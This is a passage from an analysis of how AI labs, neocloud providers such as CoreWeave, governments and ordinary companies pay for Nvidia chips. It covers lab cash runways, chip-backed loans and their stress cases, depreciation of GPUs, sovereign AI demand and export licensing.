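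Both labs can fall short of these growth rates for a while because they have investors' money to spend. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, at a price above the range it had proposed, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). If its revenue never rose above the September level, these funds would cover the payments described above until 2029 or 2030, so Anthropic looks able to pay through the end of Huang's forecast period in 2027.

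OpenAI has less financial leeway. If it received all of the $122 billion from its March funding round, and its operating losses since then roughly match the cash it has used, it would have about $90 billion left at the end of 2026. Losses at the September quarter's pace would use about $44 billion of that in 2027. OpenAI could then pay its bills through 2027, when the forecast ends, but would need new money during 2028 if spending rises as planned. It is already seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

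Anthropic's IPO is good evidence that labs could still raise money in November, less than three weeks after investors had sold technology shares over worries about AI spending. But some of the labs' money comes from their own suppliers. Anthropic (2026) announced that its May round included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. When a cloud company invests in a lab and then counts the lab's contract in its backlog, part of the payment it expects is its own money.

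### SpaceX as both lab and landlord

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, SpaceX develops its own AI models, but it owns its largest data centers and rents out part of them. It also has income from rockets and satellites. It raised $85.7 billion in its IPO in June 2026, but its free cash flow is still negative.

When the AI business was still a separate company called xAI, it used outside money to buy chips for Colossus 2, its second data center in the Memphis area. News reports in October 2025 described a plan to raise $20 billion through a special-purpose vehicle, with up to $12.5 billion in debt and the rest in shares. The vehicle would buy Nvidia's GPUs and rent them to xAI for five years. The lenders would have a claim on the chips instead of on xAI.

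In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a vehicle of this kind, run by another investment firm, Valor. The vehicle was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 systems, to lease to xAI. That would pay for 100,000 GPUs at $54,000 each, so this is probably the deal Burry criticized in June. Unlike the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus, which paid for buildings, this money went largely to Nvidia. Nvidia was paid once the systems arrived, while the investors had to recover their money from xAI's rent and from reselling the used chips.

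Anthropic has since become an important source of income for SpaceX. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Forlini reported that further deals through October raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029, all for computing on Nvidia chips. Spread evenly, that would be about $33 billion a year, more than a third of SpaceX's planned capital spending for 2026.

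SpaceX said in its IPO filing that it had enough capacity for its own models and its tenants, and that it expected to sign more such contracts, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Having two uses for the same chips makes SpaceX safer than a company with only one. But if Anthropic's sales weakened because customers wanted less AI, demand for SpaceX's own models would probably fall too.

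### Does computing limit the labs' revenue?

The labs respond to worries about their commitments by saying they would earn more if they had more computing. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argued in January 2026 that more capacity would have brought in customers and revenue faster. She cited OpenAI's growth in computing capacity from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion.

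OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity rose together, at about $10 billion a year for each gigawatt. That does not prove that capacity caused the revenue, since a company with fast-growing sales will also buy more computing. Revenue at that rate would not pay for the new contracts. Oracle's price works out to about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so OpenAI has to earn considerably more from each gigawatt than it did before 2026. Newer chips should help, because they do more work with the same power.

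The evidence is better for Anthropic. In the second quarter, it earned a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing, including the large amounts used to develop new models. It then chose to pay for short-term capacity that "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts. A company would probably do that only if it had customers waiting or urgent research to finish. Anthropic's prospectus also lists the difficulty of getting enough computing among its main risks.

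Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut prices, which a seller that can't meet demand normally has no need to do. Anthropic's price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively. The cuts may be partly because new models are cheaper to run, but the two labs are also competing for the same business customers. More computing would let both serve more of them, but wouldn't guarantee that either could charge enough to cover the rent on it.

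### What happens if a lab wants to pay less

Anthropic has little freedom to cancel most of its contracts. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of them as non-cancelable, including agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic can end those three agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft doesn't deliver. AIStockWire classes another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic's filing gives a similar figure, $213.8 billion, for arrangements that it has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met.

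The May agreement with SpaceX is much looser, as either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice, it would be certain to owe only about $4 billion of the nearly $45 billion in Bloomberg's headline. The clause is also a risk to Anthropic, because SpaceX can take the capacity back for its own models.

OpenAI's $730 billion total is harder to judge than Anthropic's larger one because OpenAI is still private and has not published its contracts, and the cancellation terms of most are undisclosed. Oracle's lenders have presumably seen more of its contract with OpenAI than the public has, and they were willing to finance it.

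Strict contract terms protect a supplier less if the lab has run out of money. The supplier could then cut off the lab and look for another customer, or keep the lab and accept lower or later payments. Its choice would depend on how scarce computing was. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, sees limited near-term contract risk for the large cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies that mainly rent out computing would be more exposed if the shortage eased, because they rely on expensive financing and need steady demand.

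The timing of any renegotiation matters more to Nvidia than the penalty. If a lab negotiates lower payments after its supplier has taken delivery of the racks, the supplier bears most of the loss, except where Nvidia has promised to help, as it has for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. If the lab and the supplier agree to delay a campus before ordering its racks, both may be better off, but Nvidia loses up to $40 billion of sales for each gigawatt.

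## How specialist AI cloud companies borrow to buy chips

Specialist AI cloud companies, or neoclouds, buy chips mostly with borrowed money, and their lenders care less about the neocloud than about the customer that will rent the chips. In December 2026 CoreWeave, the best known neocloud, borrowed $4.35 billion at about 7% to serve a contract with Meta. In late November, investors had demanded a yield of almost 18% on bonds that CoreWeave has to repay from its own funds. Nvidia's sales to neoclouds in 2027 therefore depend on how many contracts they can sign with financially strong customers, and on whether they can raise the part of the chips' price that lenders won't cover.

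### From a contract to a loan

A typical deal has five steps:

1. A tenant, such as a hyperscaler or an AI lab, agrees to rent computing capacity for several years. The contract is usually take-or-pay, so the tenant owes rent even for capacity it leaves idle.
2. The neocloud sets up a special-purpose vehicle, assigns the contract to it and sells it the chips.
3. Lenders promise the vehicle a maximum amount and pay it out in installments as the equipment arrives. The contract and the chips serve as collateral.
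4. The tenant's rent goes into the vehicle's own account. Lenders take their interest and principal from it first, and the neocloud gets what is left.
5. Once the vehicle has repaid the loan, the neocloud owns the chips free of debt and can rent them out again for whatever they will fetch.

Loan terms vary widely depending on who rents the chips. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and finds that lenders would pay for between 60% and 90% of the equipment. Interest ranged from 2.25 to 13 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in the United States. One of the loans reportedly covers 90% of the cost of chips rented to Microsoft but only 75% for chips rented to OpenAI. For $1 billion of chips, CoreWeave would have to put in $100 million of its own money if Microsoft were the customer and $250 million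 if OpenAI were.

A late data center can hurt lenders even when the tenant is rich and the contract is take-or-pay. CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as take-or-pay, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *CoreWeave* that the tenant owes rent only for capacity that CoreWeave has made available. If an event outside CoreWeave's control delays an order by 30 days, OpenAI can cancel the order and reclaim any unused prepaid fees. Meta has a similar right to a refund.

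SpaceX has made a stronger promise to the investors who own some of the chips it uses. Each quarter it pays them a twentieth of what the equipment cost, plus interest, and it reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails.

### A loan against Meta's rent

CoreWeave's December loan is a good example of the model at its strongest. The terms below come from a Chinese report on the deal, 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), and from Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (2026).

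| | |
|---|---|
| Borrower | CoreWeave Financing DDTL IV-V, a special-purpose vehicle |
| Tenant | Meta |
| Maximum amount | $4.347 billion |
| Term | Six years |
| Interest | SOFR plus 3 percentage points |
| Issue price | 98.75 cents per dollar of debt |
| Collateral | The AI chips that CoreWeave installs for Meta |
| Lead banks | Morgan Stanley and MUFG |

CoreWeave's $4.3 billion loan is for Nvidia equipment, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Before the sale, CoreWeave said the loan would finance more than 90% of the capital spending on the contract, which leaves the company to fund less than half a billion dollars itself.

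Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion of the loan, so the banks were able to cut the interest rate by a quarter of a point from the level first discussed. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%. Meta's own five-year notes, sold in November, pay 5.85%, while CoreWeave's notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9% on 25 November. Borrowing $4.35 billion costs about $315 million a year at 7.25% and about $780 million at 17.9%, so the purchase would make little sense without Meta's contract.

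### If rents fall or the tenant defaults

CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. In the loan's final two years, repayment depends on customers renewing their contracts or new ones renting the chips.

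Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of racks, signs a three-year contract with a tenant and borrows $800 million for five years at 8%. Equal yearly payments on the loan come to about $200 million. The tenant pays $360 million a year, and power, buildings and staff cost $80 million. That leaves $280 million, or 1.4 times the loan payment, the same ratio used to set repayments on two of CoreWeave's older loans.

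The table shows each year's cash after operating costs, in millions of dollars. In the two default cases, the tenant stops paying after two years and the chips sit idle for six months before a new tenant arrives.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total shortfall against loan payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant renews at the same rent | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 0 |
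| Rent falls by a third when the contract ends | 280 | 280 | 280 | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Tenant defaults, new tenant pays the old rent | 280 | 280 | 100 | 280 | 280 | 100 |
| Tenant defaults, new tenant pays a third less | 280 | 280 | 40 | 160 | 160 | 240 |

If rent falls by a third, the cash available for loan payments falls by 43%, because operating costs stay the same. The neocloud is $40 million short in each of the last two years. The $240 million it had left over during the first three years would cover the gap, but a fast-growing company has probably spent that money on its next data center. Lenders could also give it more time. At the lower rent, the neocloud would pay off the loan during the sixth year, if customers still wanted to rent the chips by then.

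A default is worse mainly because it comes earlier. After two years the vehicle still owes about $516 million, so lenders who seized the chips would need to sell them for more than half their original price to recover all their money. The outcome in the table's last row is most likely if the tenant failed because demand for AI had fallen generally.

Cautious lenders could ignore any income after the contract ends. At the same 1.4 ratio, three years of rent would then support a loan of about $515 million instead of $800 million. So about $285 million of the funding for this $1 billion purchase depends on what lenders believe three-year-old chips will earn. If lenders lower that estimate, neoclouds can afford fewer new chips.

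### CoreWeave's own debts

CoreWeave's debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026 to about $46.9 billion at the end of September. The average interest rate was 7.9%, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The company spent faster than it earned during the quarter.

| CoreWeave, July to September 2026 | |
|---|---|
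| Revenue | $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year |
| Interest | $846 million, up from $310 million |
| Net loss | $709 million, up from $110 million |
| Capital spending | $14.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | –$7.5 billion |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). If three-quarters of that went to Nvidia, about $28 billion, it would be less than 7% of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2027, so Nvidia could lose CoreWeave as a customer and still reach $1 trillion.

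CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.98 billion of cash during the quarter, after interest. That figure would have been slightly negative without a $2.13 billion increase in customers' advance payments. But the amount customers owed CoreWeave also rose by $1.74 billion, which held down the cash figure and makes the underlying business look weaker than it is.

CoreWeave's parent company, rather than its special-purpose vehicles, took on most of the group's new debt in the first nine months of 2026. Total debt grew by $25.9 billion, of which the vehicles accounted for about $8 billion. The parent took on the rest, including $14.5 billion of ordinary and convertible notes. It also owed $6.9 billion under vendor financing, up from $4.2 billion in June. The parent has to pay its overheads, the interest on its own notes, and the share of equipment costs that the chip-backed loans don't cover. It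 also guarantees nearly all of the vehicles' loans.

CoreWeave owes $11 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.2 billion it owed for that year as of June. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that 43% to 62% of the 2027 principal, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, falls outside the financing vehicles, so CoreWeave can't simply repay it from a customer's rental payments.

Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, said in November that the parent company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". It plans to rely on chip-backed loans, vendor financing, cash flow and customer prepayments. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. That money is cheap, but CoreWeave may have to return some of it. During the quarter, it stopped counting $1.9 billion of prepayments as future revenue because the contracts had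 become cancelable.

CoreWeave once depended mainly on Microsoft, which provided 62% of its revenue in 2024 and 71% in the second quarter of 2025. Microsoft's share has probably fallen since, because by the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion and Meta had signed one worth up to $14.2 billion. In December 2026 CoreWeave announced a $3 billion investment by Jane Street, a trading firm that is also a $6 billion customer.

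Other neoclouds rely on some of the same customers. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft in September 2025 and a $3 billion one with Meta two months later. It planned to borrow against the Microsoft contract to help pay for the equipment. The Australian company IREN, a former bitcoin miner, won a five-year, $9.7 billion contract from Microsoft in November 2025. It agreed to buy the chips and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, equal to about three years of Microsoft's payments. Microsoft prepaid a fifth of the contract.

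### Who lends

The first large loans against Nvidia's chips came from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies rather than through a bank or the bond market. Magnetar and Blackstone led a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave in 2023. Blackstone led another of $7.5 billion in 2024, and its riskiest part carried a margin of 13 percentage points over the benchmark rate. Lenders charged such high rates because no one knew much about what a used AI chip would be worth.

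Large banks now arrange much of this lending and usually pass some of it on to other investors. JPMorgan and MUFG led CoreWeave's August loan. Insurers and fund managers can buy into loans with investment-grade ratings, such as the Meta loan. The parent company has raised money by selling high-yield ("junk") bonds and convertible notes.

Private credit may become more important again. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit funds could finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Carlyle also advised lenders to limit their exposure to AI computing before the build-out speeds up further. If lenders do so, some neoclouds could reach those limits even if they have good contracts.

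### How long chips keep earning

Burry criticized Nvidia in November 2025 as part of a wider argument about depreciation. If a company assumes its chips will last longer, it records less depreciation each year and its profit looks higher. Burry argued that Nvidia's chips became outdated in two to three years, while their owners assumed five or six. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

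CoreWeave depreciates its computing equipment over six years. If all of the $14.5 billion it spent in the September quarter went on such equipment, the annual depreciation would be $2.4 billion over six years, or $4.8 billion over three. The extra $2.4 billion a year, from one quarter's purchases, is more than CoreWeave's annualized earnings before interest for that quarter, even on its own adjusted figures.

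Nvidia replied in its memo to analysts that customers depreciated their chips over four to six years because the chips lasted that long. It cited its A100 chip, released in 2020, which it said was still heavily used and profitable for its owners. Burry answered that a chip could be in use without being worth much.

Rental prices are better evidence on this question than accounting policies, and at the time they supported Burry's view. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports that spot rents for the H100, the main Hopper-generation chip, fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, while owners were lengthening the lifespans they assumed for their chips. In the example above, a fall that large when the contract ended would leave $75 million a year toward a loan payment of $200 million.

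Rental prices then rose in 2026. CoreWeave's management said it had raised prices across its products by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Ampere and Hopper chips cost 30% to 50% more to rent than in the previous quarter. The A100, an Ampere chip, was six years old by then, so the increase is strong evidence against a useful life of two or three years, at least while computing is scarce. It doesn't show that rents have recovered fully, since a price that has fallen by 57% has to more than double to recover.

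Prices for newer capacity suggest that tenants don't expect the shortage to last. CoreWeave charges $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt on contracts of four or five years, and more than $40 million on short ones. If a Blackwell GPU needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that is roughly $5 an hour on a long contract and $9 on a short one. Tenants pay some of the difference for flexibility. But if they expected rents to stay at $9, they would be eager to lock in $5 for several years, and CoreWeave would have little reason to offer it.

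Burry could still be right about some older chips, but for a different reason. A company that can't get more electricity might do better to replace working chips with new ones. CoreWeave earned about $9 million per megawatt at an annual rate in the September quarter, less than half of what its new long contracts pay. Vera Rubin systems cost about $40 million per megawatt, so the extra rent would cover the purchase in roughly three years. Nvidia would gain from such replacements, but a lender counting on income from the old chips would not, unless the neocloud repaid the loan first.

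### Tighter terms in the autumn of 2026

Lenders started to worry about more than the age of the chips. CoreWeave sold bonds yielding 9.675% in June 2026, and by mid-October the yield had reached about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The average yield on junk bonds was 8.41%, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 12% of the insured amount per year.

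On 14 October alone, CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5%. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found no clear trigger, although high inflation figures had pushed up interest rates that morning. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstood a new kind of company. The article also reported that several companies had delayed stock market listings, including Firmus, an Australian data center operator in which Nvidia has invested.

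Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while junk-bond investors were waiting for the US midterm elections, according to *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). The loan gives Nebius time, but the company has to replace it by the autumn of 2027, before Nvidia's forecast period ends.

Loan terms also became tougher after the elections because the sell-off in technology stocks and voters' hostility to data centers had made lenders more cautious. Banks wanted higher interest and stricter proof that projects would produce enough cash, even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, and some neoclouds shelved planned bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

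Musk had gone further in late October, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers. He predicted that most of the 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk has a stake in this, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds and, by his account, had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. CoreWeave's December loan shows he overstated the lack of credit, because nearly all of CoreWeave's income comes from AI data centers and investors still offered more than twice what it asked for.

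The lenders were relying on Meta's rent, however, and few of the smaller neoclouds have a tenant like that. If a neocloud with a hyperscaler as its tenant can't borrow, Nvidia may still sell the chips, because the hyperscaler can buy them for its own data centers if it has the space and power. Neoclouds that rent to start-ups or to a loss-making lab have no such alternative buyer, so their orders for 2027 are the most likely to fall through.

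## What governments and ordinary companies buy

Many governments and ordinary companies pay for chips from taxes, oil income or the profits of other businesses, so their purchases could make Nvidia less dependent on hyperscalers and AI labs. Nvidia counts most of these purchases in ACIE, along with those of the neoclouds. Its sovereign business brought in more than $30 billion in fiscal 2026, but much of that came from commercial cloud companies, some of which rent their chips to American customers. Carmakers, banks, drugmakers and manufacturers spent about $15 billion on systems for their own sites in the year to July 2026.

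### How much of Nvidia's revenue is sovereign

Kress gave the $30 billion figure in February 2026 and said it was more than triple the previous year's, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Sovereign sales in fiscal 2025 were therefore roughly $10 billion or less of Nvidia's reported $130.5 billion in total revenue. Their share of revenue rose from under 8% to about 14% in a year.

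Since then Nvidia has given only growth rates. The last column of the table is an estimate. It assumes that sovereign buyers made up the same share of data center revenue in the quarter to April 2025 as in all of fiscal 2026, which would put revenue from them that quarter at about $6 billion.

| Period | Growth reported by Nvidia | Sovereign revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | – | About $10 billion at most |
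| Fiscal 2026 | More than tripled | More than $30 billion |
| Quarter to April 2026 | Up more than 80% in a year | About $11 billion (estimate) |
| Quarter to July 2026 | Up 35% in a quarter, more than tripled in a year | About $15 billion (estimate) |

The growth rates for the two quarters are consistent only if sovereign sales fell by about a fifth between the same two quarters of the previous year. The tripling in July therefore partly reflects a weak quarter a year earlier. If sovereign sales then kept pace with the rest of ACIE, they will reach about $63 billion in fiscal 2027, or 15% of Nvidia's revenue, hardly more than the year before. They may have grown faster, since Cailian Press reported in its summary of the November call that there was nearly threefold growth for sovereign and "physical" AI, Nvidia's term for robots, self-driving cars and industrial machines.

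### What Nvidia counts as sovereign

Nvidia defines "sovereign AI" broadly. Patience (2026), in *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, an analyst's note for the research firm Futurum, found that Nvidia used the term mainly as a revenue category. Huang grouped it with regional clouds, industrial sites and companies' own data centers. Buyers in this group all have a reason not to rely on a hyperscaler's public cloud, such as regulation, reliability or the need for a fast response. Governments usually mean something stricter by the term, including control over the infrastructure and, for some, independence from American suppliers such as Nvidia.

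Kress said in August that Nvidia's sovereign business ran "primarily through the regional neoclouds", according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Most of the money therefore comes to Nvidia from these local cloud companies rather than from governments. She said a country could give land and power to a local cloud company in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler. A state can support a project this way without paying for any chips, but the cloud company still has to borrow the money to buy them and find tenants.

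Kress named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources of sovereign revenue in fiscal 2026. None is in the Gulf, where governments had announced the most ambitious plans. The Netherlands is probably on the list because of Nebius, the Amsterdam neocloud that rents computing capacity to Microsoft and Meta. If Nvidia counts all of Nebius's purchases as sovereign, some of that revenue depends on hyperscaler budgets, as the rest of its business does.

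### Four projects and their tenants

Four well-known projects show how much government involvement varies. The chip numbers in the table are for licensed, promised or purchased chips, and fewer may be running.

| Project | Announced size | Chips | Source of money | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, some of them in the US | US license for up to 35,000 GB300s (November 2025) | The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and debt | xAI, Amazon's cloud and Saudi customers |
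| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026 | US license for up to 35,000 GB300s, granted to the developer G42 (November 2025) | G42, whose shareholders include a state fund and Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Nscale's Loughton campus, England | 50 megawatts at first | About 23,000 GB300s, due from early 2027 | Private investors and debt | Microsoft |
| South Korea's national program | More than 260,000 GPUs | About 13,000 in the government's first purchase | State budget for about 50,000, companies for the rest | Universities, start-ups and the companies themselves |

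Humain and Stargate UAE are backed by state money, but each counts on an American AI lab as a major user. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI a few months later, so Saudi Arabia was helping to fund a lab that was due to become its tenant. G42 is building the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. If OpenAI had to cut its computing plans, Stargate UAE would be as exposed as Oracle's campuses in Texas.

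Nscale is a British neocloud whose Loughton campus was among the investments announced during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. The British government promoted these investments as strengthening the country's own AI capacity, but Microsoft is due to rent the Loughton chips for its Azure cloud. For Nvidia, this is a sale to a neocloud with a very creditworthy tenant, and further sales like it depend on Microsoft's budget.

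South Korea comes closest to the usual idea of sovereign demand. The government spent about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) on its first purchase and planned to give researchers and start-ups access to most of those chips. But private companies (Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver) are to buy about four-fifths of the 260,000 chips. Deutsche Telekom's "industrial AI cloud" in Munich, which opened in early 2026 with close to 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, also serves mainly domestic customers. Deutsche Telekom paid the cost of about €1 billion as a business investment.

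These projects are small compared with Nvidia's sovereign revenue. Governments have licensed or bought, or tenants have contracted for, about 106,000 of the chips in the table. At the $54,000 per GPU that a financing vehicle paid for xAI's equipment, those chips would cost about $5.7 billion, less than a fifth of Nvidia's sovereign sales in fiscal 2026 alone. The rest of those sales must come mostly from less prominent buyers, and Kress's description suggests these are largely regional neoclouds. She named Yotta and Neysa in India, Firmus in Australia, YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia and Cassava Technologies in Africa, among others. According to Moomoo's transcript of the May call, nearly 40 countries have Nvidia AI infrastructure.

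Having customers in many countries protects Nvidia against a policy change in any one of them. It protects less against a credit squeeze, because a neocloud in Malaysia or Australia needs lenders just as CoreWeave does, and usually has weaker tenants.

### Which orders need a license

Since October 2023, the United States has required export licenses for advanced AI chips going to much of the Middle East, including the Gulf, extending controls it had imposed on China a year earlier. The Commerce Department reviews the applications and can attach conditions, such as security measures and reports on who uses the chips. Buyers in Britain, Germany, Japan or South Korea generally do not need a license.

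The licenses issued in November 2025 covered far fewer chips than the projects would need. At roughly two kilowatts each, 35,000 GB300s would use about 70 megawatts, which is 7% of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt and about a third of its first phase. Nvidia might include later phases in its demand forecasts, but it can't ship the chips for them until the US government approves the exports. American cloud companies can apply separately for their own data centers in the region, and Microsoft obtained licenses for the UAE two months before G42 did. This favors projects with American operators, so Gulf demand depends more on the companies that already dominate Nvidia's sales.

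No Gulf country was among the main sovereign buyers in fiscal 2026, probably because the licenses came only about ten weeks before the year ended. Sales to the region could therefore grow in 2027. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have money and electricity, which many other buyers lack, so they could take over orders that other customers cancel, if the US government allows it.

### Why Nvidia leaves China out of its guidance

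Sales to China need the approval of two governments. In fiscal 2025, China accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue. In April 2025, the US government began requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. It started granting those licenses that summer, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. "Sizable purchase orders never materialized in the quarter due to geopolitical issues," Kress said in November, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She also blamed stronger Chinese competitors.

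The same thing nearly happened again with the more powerful H200. Kress reported in February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Some shipments had gone through by the July quarter, but they brought in less than $900 million and had a lower profit margin than Nvidia's other products.

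Nvidia has therefore assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecasts. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) and *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (EconoTimes, 2026) both reported that the $130 billion guidance for the January 2027 quarter still excluded this revenue. New restrictions on China could hardly reduce the sales Nvidia expects. A surge in sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, would not count toward Huang's $1 trillion either.

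Tighter export rules elsewhere would do more harm. If the US government made it harder to ship chips to the Gulf or Southeast Asia, Nvidia would lose orders that its forecasts do include, although other customers would probably take those chips while supply was short. Cailian Press listed new US export controls among the uncertainties facing Nvidia in November 2026. On the day of the results, Nvidia said its board had set up a committee of independent directors and outside advisers to oversee national security and export controls.

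### What companies buy for their own sites

Ordinary companies can buy servers with Nvidia's chips or rent them from a cloud provider. In August, Kress gave partial figures for purchases. Over the previous four quarters, carmakers had spent $8 billion on systems for their own sites, while financial services, manufacturing and health care together had spent $7 billion.

The $15 billion total is about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the period and 14% of its ACIE revenue, which was about $109 billion in Nvidia's revised figures. It excludes some industries, such as energy and retail, but includes those Nvidia most often uses as examples. The carmakers' $8 billion doesn't include chips that go into vehicles, a much smaller business that brought in $604 million in the quarter to January 2026. Carmakers use the larger systems mainly to train and test driving software, and Tesla is presumably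 one of the biggest buyers. If so, part of this demand also depends on Elon Musk, whose SpaceX is already one of Nvidia's largest customers.

Other buyers are more independent. Bristol Myers Squibb is investing in a Vera Rubin system for drug research, after similar projects at Roche and Lilly. Samsung uses Nvidia's software to speed up the calculations behind chip manufacturing. Trading firms such as Hudson River Trading and Jane Street use the chips to develop trading strategies. Jane Street also rents computing power from CoreWeave, so the on-site figure understates what such companies spend on Nvidia-based computing.

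Rented computing is much harder to measure because Nvidia records it as a sale to the cloud company. Kress expected Nvidia's neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. At $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, the additional 5 gigawatts would have brought Nvidia about $125 billion, or roughly 70% of the ACIE revenue it can expect in fiscal 2027. This estimate is rough because neoclouds install chips some time after Nvidia records the sale, but it suggests that ACIE is mostly a neocloud business. Kress said these companies were adding capacity for enterprises, start-ups and governments, but also for hyperscalers.

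### Dell, HPE and Super Micro

Companies usually buy Nvidia's chips inside servers from Dell, HPE or a similar seller, so server makers' orders may be a way to measure enterprise demand. Dell took more than $64 billion of orders for AI servers in its fiscal year to January 2026, shipped about $25 billion and ended the year with a backlog of $43 billion. It expected about $50 billion of AI server revenue in the following year.

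Ordinary companies account for an unknown share of Dell's orders for the year, and neoclouds for a good deal of them. IREN's $5.8 billion purchase to serve Microsoft would alone make up about 9%. Dell has also supplied CoreWeave and xAI. It has thousands of smaller customers for AI servers, but together they could spend less than one neocloud.

Super Micro's sales are even more concentrated, with a single customer providing about 63% of its $12.7 billion revenue in the quarter to December 2025. HPE has focused on governments and companies, and its AI backlog was only $4.7 billion at the end of October 2025, about a ninth of Dell's backlog three months later. This gap fits Nvidia's figures, in which purchases by ordinary companies are a small part of the total, though HPE may simply have lost business to Dell.

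### How much protection this variety gives

Huang said in March that Nvidia was seeing "tremendous customer diversity" outside the large clouds, according to Constellation Research. He has also argued that this part of the business should grow faster than hyperscalers' capital spending. It has many buyers, most need a complete system, and few could design their own chips, so Nvidia does not face the competition from in-house chips that it faces at Google and Amazon.

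That argument is convincing for a drugmaker or a South Korean university. It is weaker for the largest customers in ACIE, because an AI lab can run its models on Google's chips instead. Some governments may also prefer a local supplier once one becomes good enough, for the same reasons they avoid American clouds.

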